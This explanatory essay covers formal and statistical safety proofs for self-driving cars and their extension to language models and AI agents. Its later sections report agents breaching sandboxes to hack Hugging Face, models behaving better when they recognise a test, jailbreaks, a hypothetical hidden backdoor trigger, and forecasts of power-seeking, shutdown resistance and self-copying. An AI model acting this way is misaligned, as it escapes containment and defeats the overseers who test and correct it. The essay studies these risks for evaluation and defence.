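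With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to ensure that a car never causes an accident. They do not aim to prevent every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it. On the available accounts, the Waymo car could have obeyed every rule in both of the deaths in the company's record.

The rules also depend on how other people drive. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that RSS reduces future safety to a condition the car can check now, and that this is impossible without assumptions about other vehicles. If the car in front brakes harder than b_max, the proof fails. Setting b_max to infinity would remove the assumption, but then the car would have to treat every car ahead as standing still. In the example, the safe distance would grow from 40.5 to 72.4 metres, or from 1.6 to 2.9 seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues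 think this would block traffic, so they want regulators to choose reasonable values. The guarantee therefore depends on a number that regulators would choose partly to keep traffic moving.

### Ice, hills and better brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined these constants under real road conditions. Weast worked for Intel, which funded the research and used RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, so the criticism comes from people who wanted the rules to work.

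Koopman and colleagues first found a gap in the formula. It compares where the two cars stop, and its proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Suppose instead that the rear car is doing 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is doing 20 and brakes at 3. Ignoring the response time, the rear car stops after 56 metres and the front car after 67, so the formula requires no distance between them. But the rear car gains 10 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so they crash if they start less than 10 metres apart. The researchers found such cases partly through simulation and added a term to the formula to cover them.

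The constants were a bigger problem. A car's braking depends on tyre friction, the slope of the road, and whether the car is turning, because steering leaves the tyres less grip for braking. A car with a friction coefficient of 0.1, roughly that of ice, cannot slow down at all on a 10% downhill slope. Some tyres have a coefficient above 1, so there is no firm upper limit on how hard the car in front can brake either.

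Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second under many combinations of braking ability. These are some of their results.

| Weakest braking of the rear car | Hardest braking of the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1g | 0.3g | 1.4 metres |
| 0.6g | 1g | 40.5 metres |
| 0.3g | 1g | 100.1 metres |
| 0.05g | 1g | 695.3 metres |
| 0.05g | no limit | 727.2 metres |

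A car that always kept 727 metres clear would be useless on a summer's day, but always keeping 40 metres would be dangerous on ice. The right distance depends on the strip of road under each tyre, so knowing the weather in the area isn't enough to choose it. The front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

Their solution is to divide the operating domain into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and prove the car safe within each region's limits. The car then estimates which region it is in. For example, when the temperature is near freezing, it might switch to a region with more cautious limits before a bridge, even if it has detected no ice. The only uncertainty left is the probability that the car has chosen the right region. They say that calling a value the worst case when it holds only most of the time "simply buries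 the problem", and they consider their approach more honest.

A company could start with cautious limits everywhere, such as a top speed of 20 kilometres per hour, and relax them one region at a time. But a formal proof can't show how often the car will mistake ice for a wet road.

### Why "there is a pedestrian" is hard to prove

All these proofs assume the obstacle's position is known. In a real car, that position usually comes from a neural network that interprets camera images, and if the network misses a pedestrian, the car can obey every rule and still hit them.

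Researchers can prove some things about neural networks. A typical proof takes a single image, such as one of a pedestrian, and shows that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than, for example, 1%. This covers infinitely many images, but it doesn't show that the original answer was right. It also doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step further to the left, because that changes many pixels by much more than 1%.

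Network size is one obstacle to proving more. In many networks each unit is either on or off for a given image, and each pattern of on and off units reduces the network to a simple formula. A network with only 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers use bounds to rule out most patterns without checking each one, but in *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) considered the large vision networks in self-driving cars beyond the methods of the time. Five years later, that judgement may be too pessimistic.

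Better verifiers would not solve the other problem, specifying what the network should do. Engineers would want to prove something like "whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the network reports one". To state this mathematically, they would have to define which images show a pedestrian, including one who is in a wheelchair, in costume, or half hidden behind a van at dusk. If they had that definition, they could use it to detect pedestrians without the network. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody has such a definition.

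Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore treat sensing statistically. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate the sensors for a target of one death per billion hours, if at least two independent subsystems can detect every object. The rule of three could account for these figures. If each subsystem runs for 100,000 hours without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 hours, and two independent subsystems would both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours.

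The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent, as it was for the multiple versions of flight software that Butler and Finelli considered. Heavy snow can disrupt cameras and lidar at the same time, and showing directly that joint failures are rare enough would again take billions of hours of testing.

### Proving less about the car

Jackson and his co-authors looked for a claim about perception that engineers could state and prove. They started from the safety monitor, a simple program that can overrule the main software. A monitor with its own simple perception will tend either to brake for snowflakes or to miss motorcycles. More sophisticated perception could prevent both mistakes, but it would make the monitor too complex to verify.

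In their design, the main software gives the monitor a certificate, which consists of a proposed action and the sensor readings that justify it. The sensors sign their readings so that the main software can't forge them. The monitor only has to check the certificate, which is much easier than producing it.

Their main example uses lidar. If a laser beam travels 40 metres before something reflects it, nothing solid was in its way for 40 metres. The software picks out readings that cover the lane ahead and leaves out the reflections from snowflakes. The monitor checks three things:

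1. Every reading is at least a stopping distance away.
2. The readings extend to all four edges of the lane's cross-section.
3. The gaps between them are smaller than a set limit.

If all three are true, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. This replaces "there is no pedestrian" with a geometric statement that engineers can write down exactly.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produces the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometry for up to 100 readings. The monitor's small size matters because formal proof takes a lot of work. The researchers cite an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines that took 25 to 30 person-years to verify.

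They also tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti when the way was clear. When they altered the main software to ignore plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate.

The guarantee is narrow. The lidar can miss a tall, thin pole that fits between its readings, and the monitor does not distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The guarantee also depends on the lidar and the brakes working correctly. The lidar certificate assumes that the lane's position is correct, and Jackson and colleagues had not yet verified the separate monitor that checks it. Even a perfect certificate shows only that the lane is empty now, so it would not have revealed the approaching pedestrian in Koren and colleagues' simulation.

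### Measuring the bounds on the way

If a proof needs numbers that nobody knows in advance, the vehicle can measure them as it goes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Platzer co-wrote, proves a controller safe for any values of certain bounds and then lets the vehicle tighten those bounds while it runs. The shield in the title is a monitor that replaces any action it cannot show to be safe with one that it can.

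For the braking car, the method might start with a measured braking of 8 metres per second per second and a sensor error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. To keep the chance of overestimating its brakes to one in a million, the car has to subtract 2.4 and assume braking of 5.6. It then allows 35.6 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If 100 independent measurements also average 8, the car needs to subtract only 0.24, and the distance falls to 25.8 metres.

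One of their examples is a train on a track of unknown slope. They assume a limit on how much the slope's effect can change per metre, so a measurement in one place also bounds the slope nearby, just as a derivative bound limits a function's values between two tests.

Each new estimate uses up part of a fixed total failure probability, such as one in a million. Once that total is used up, the vehicle keeps its current bounds. It also can't choose which measurements to use after seeing their values, because it could then keep only the favorable ones. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of the vehicle becoming unsafe at any point in the run is no more than the fixed total, however its learning program behaves.

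This is a claim about probability, and it holds only if the equations have the right form, the errors follow the stated distribution, and, in the train example, the limit on the slope is correct. If the sensor always reads 2 too high, averaging a thousand readings will not remove the error. If the road freezes after the car has measured its braking on a dry surface, a bound that treats braking as constant will be wrong.

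### Does proof only move the question?

A sceptic can object that every bound in these proofs came from measurement. Someone tested the brakes and decided that they always slow the car by at least 7 metres per second per second, but no finite number of tests can show this. On this view, the proof leaves the universal claim about the real car no better established than before.

I would put the point less strongly for claims about crash rates, because if the model is otherwise accurate, a crash that the proof rules out can happen only when one of the model's assumptions fails.

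 The crash rate is therefore no higher than the rate at which the assumptions fail.

That alone does not reduce the testing needed. By the rule of three, showing that the brakes fall short less than once in 100 million miles takes 300 million miles, about as many as in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Any reduction has to come from the ways measuring brakes is easier than counting crashes.

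A brake test measures how close the car came to the limit, which a mile driven without a crash does not. Engineers can also run thousands of brake tests on the worst surfaces they can find without endangering the public. Checking the assumed distribution of a sensor's errors out to errors that occur once in a million readings takes about 3 million independent readings, which a sensor that gives ten a second could supply in 83 hours. The car can also keep checking that a physical bound holds while it drives.

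Updating the driving software doesn't change the tyres, so the brake tests and the proof, unlike test mileage, remain valid if a verified monitor still controls what the car may do.

Other engineers already rely on this kind of argument. To show that a new skyscraper will stand, they calculate its stability under the forces they expect, using measurements of the strength of steel and the force of the wind. As Jackson and colleagues note, nobody tests a large sample of skyscrapers to establish this.

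The reply is convincing for brakes, tyres and response times, because physics explains their limits and engineers can test them directly. It is weaker for other drivers, who can do things that no one thought to include in the model. Proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI would extend such proofs to general AI systems, which requires modelling much more than a road.

Formal proof mostly cannot give this guarantee for perception. How often a network misses a pedestrian is itself a failure rate, and the only known way to measure it is to show the network a great many pedestrians. Engineers can use recordings instead of public roads, which is safer and faster, but the recordings have to include the rare pedestrians the network would miss.

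## Does the argument hold for language models and AI agents?

Developers test a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by sending it prompts and checking its answers. The formula for a test without failures applies to prompts as well as miles driven, because it assumes only that the trials are independent and have the same failure rate. If 100,000 test prompts produce no harmful answer, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a model that receives a billion queries a day could still give up to about 30,000 harmful answers a day.

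Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day.

| Test prompts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 a day |
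| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 a day |
| 1.1 trillion | 1 in 365 billion | 1 a year |

Running test prompts is easier than driving test miles. A company that serves a billion queries a day could run 3 billion test prompts in three days on the same computers. Checking the answers is harder, since people who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 4,000 working years in total. The company would have to use another program to grade them, and if that program missed half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would double. The prompts also have to be independent. If a company writes 100,000 prompts by varying 1,000 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent prompts would.

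The universal claim is harder to defend for language models than for cars. A language model usually picks each word at random from a list in which every word has a probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely words, every harmful sentence has some chance of appearing, so the claim that no prompt can produce one is false whatever the tests show.

If the model always picks the most likely word, the claim could be true. In that case, Platzer and Clarke's theorem does not rule out proving it by testing, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. But a model with a vocabulary of about 48,000 words and word fragments has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible prompts made of just ten of them, which is too many to test.

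### When test prompts don't resemble real use

A bound on the failure rate from test prompts applies to real use only if the real prompts are similar to the test prompts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. "Probably" here means with 63% confidence, and the bound may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

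A car company can at least list the roads, speeds and weather its cars are meant for, but a general chatbot accepts any text, and people keep finding new uses for it. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past queries or a small trial release, which helps if future users behave like past ones.

Some users try to make models fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Suppose an ordinary prompt has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer, but 1% of prompts come from attackers who seek such answers and succeed once in 1,000 tries. A test with 100,000 ordinary prompts would have a 99% chance of finding no harmful answers. At a billion queries a day, ordinary users would get about 100 harmful answers and attackers about 10,000. If an attacker published a prompt that worked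 reliably, others could copy it and the number would rise further.

Developers can add hostile prompts to the test, but the result then covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of.

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Longer tasks give it more chances to cause harm. If each action has a 3 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, about 3% of tasks with 1,000 actions will cause harm. A model's clean record in conversation is also weak evidence that it will be safe as an agent that can run code, much as miles driven on dry roads are weak evidence that a car will be safe in snow.

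Testing an agent can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relied on sandboxes (isolated computer environments) to contain its models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

Passing a test is also weak evidence of safety if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now advises developers to track this recognition and set blocking thresholds for it.

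Developers usually have no human benchmark rate either. Kalra and Paddock could take theirs from national road statistics, but nobody records the rate at which people give out instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers therefore have to choose an acceptable rate themselves, based on the severity of the harm. One rude answer in a billion would be very good performance even if it happened every day, but a single usable recipe for a pandemic virus each year could be catastrophic.

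### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to appear. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on very small language models. They chose words and word fragments that the models produced with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion on random text of a given type. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

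One approach used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produce the chosen output. The other, which didn't need such inputs, recorded the model's internal state in each run, split each state into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better than the other approach.

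Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion ordinary samples. An output with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in that many samples, so the reference values for the rarest outputs could easily be wrong by half.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied full-size commercial models. A model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next, so they give each prompt an elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% looks safe in 99 tests out of 100. But a developer can use the probability that the model assigns to each word to calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence, even if the model never writes it during testing.

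Their forecast has four steps:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues argue that the Gumbel distribution is the one that fits this case.

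Suppose the worst 1 in 100 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have one of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should elicit the failure about 0.2% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a billion about 45%. A test that took one answer from each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no failures.

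Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

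The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure come from the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer who uses such a forecast to approve a model therefore needs a large safety margin.

They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 for the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those on which no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not.

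The largest gap between test and forecast in these experiments was about a thousandfold. The gap between 1,000 test prompts and a billion queries is a millionfold, which Jones and colleagues call only slightly more extrapolation. That seems too confident, because in one of their experiments the forecasts became more biased as the gap grew.

A straight line through the ten worst prompts also cannot reveal a failure with a different cause. Suppose somebody has hidden a fault in the model, triggered by a phrase that occurs in 1 in 10 million prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly not contain the phrase, so the line will look the same with or without the fault. At a billion queries a day, the phrase would occur about 100 times daily. Like the rare-event simulation that missed the cyclists, the forecast can miss one kind of failure even when it is precise about another. Jones and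 colleagues also did not study changes in the kind of prompt, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt.

In later work on small models, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs and then estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton corrected for such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal states, moving towards the rare output in stages.

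When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the recombination method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better error for a safety decision. But their largest model had only four layers, so the results provide little evidence about how either method would work on a commercial model.

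### A guarantee from a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone cannot provide enough confidence in the most dangerous AI systems. They propose a family of methods called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
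- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The proof that a braking car never reaches an obstacle already uses a world model (the car's equations of motion), a specification ("the distance stays above zero") and a verifier (KeYmaera X).

Their strongest comparison is with bridges. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

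Dalrymple and colleagues accept an absolute proof as a guarantee, but they also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that is certain to converge as the computer runs longer. They allow a safety case to use empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both, and they name road mileage as the simplest kind of empirical evidence. They expect more dangerous systems to need a world model because tests depend so heavily on how closely test conditions resemble real use.

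They also explain how to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that holds for n steps of the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Showing that ε is that small still takes 3 million independent steps without an error, by the rule of three.

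### Can anyone model what an AI system will do to people?

Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain faults but proved nothing about the landing, or even about whether a broken transistor might stop the computer.

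In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, raised an objection similar to the brake-test sceptic's. He said that a world model only moves the problem. He also considers even a small language model, with a few billion adjustable numbers, far too large for existing verification tools. He said that a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove their products safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

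*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, answers both critics, mainly by arguing that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Engineers need a model that includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes much that could not. They can then monitor the running system and switch to a cautious backup if measurements contradict the model, as ModelPlex does for a car.

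The size of language models is also less of an obstacle than Hatfield-Dodds suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check each output instead of the model that produced it, just as the toy car's safety monitor checked a certificate and not the software behind it. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

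These replies work best where physics or computer code limits what can happen, and much less well where the outcome depends on people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would model human psychology in a way that safely covers everything people might do. This is the hardest question for the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. In traffic, such a proof must already either assume a limit on how hard other cars can brake or require a following distance so long that it blocks the road. For a chatbot, a model that allowed every possible reaction to medical advice would rule out giving any.

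Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This does not follow, because an attacker's plan may need to work only once, while a guarantee has to cover every case. A system can also do harm because its world model is wrong.

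Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. The co-author replies that short guarantees can be enough if a simpler controller can always return the system to safety. In a car, that controller can brake, but a chatbot has no way to take back an answer that somebody has already read.

The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow claims about software, such as "this agent cannot send data outside this network". Even a sympathetic commenter on the reply thought that most of the plan was in its infancy and that software security was the part worth saving. Proving that an agent cannot send data outside its network would be valuable after the Hugging Face incident, but it would not show that the agent's work inside the network was harmless.

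### What developers now ask of test evidence

Most leading AI companies have written policies on testing for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation institute METR, lists twelve companies with such policies and describes evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it released a highly capable model. That phrase does not specify an acceptable rate of severe harm, and without one nobody can calculate how many tests are needed.

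After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to seek evidence earlier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), in August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. Testing smaller runs first limits the danger of the test, but relies on them to predict what a larger run will produce.

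In September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any such run on the most advanced models continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about a given context. Stating that context is a large part of the work of making a safety case for a general model.

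OpenAI's safety guidelines cover training but not deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, each with the power to veto the training run, and that any incident should count against those in charge of the run in their performance reviews. These rules give the reviewers a reason to be careful but don't specify how much evidence is enough.

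OpenAI seems to recognise this gap. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company's hope that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders propose that companies show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. But its chief scientist accepts that these scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify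 the ones OpenAI has published.

Monitoring is a sensible priority because it can make the required sample sizes manageable. Suppose a monitor checks every answer before the user sees it. If it catches all of 300 harmful answers planted by the developer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share it misses. If the model also gave no harmful answers to 100,000 test prompts, the monitor lowers the upper bound on harmful answers reaching users from 30,000 a day to 300. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, provided that the planted answers resemble those the model would produce.

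A monitor for agents also has to be fast. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and that staff should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after detection. OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, so a developer would have to repeat the test with planted failures for each new model.
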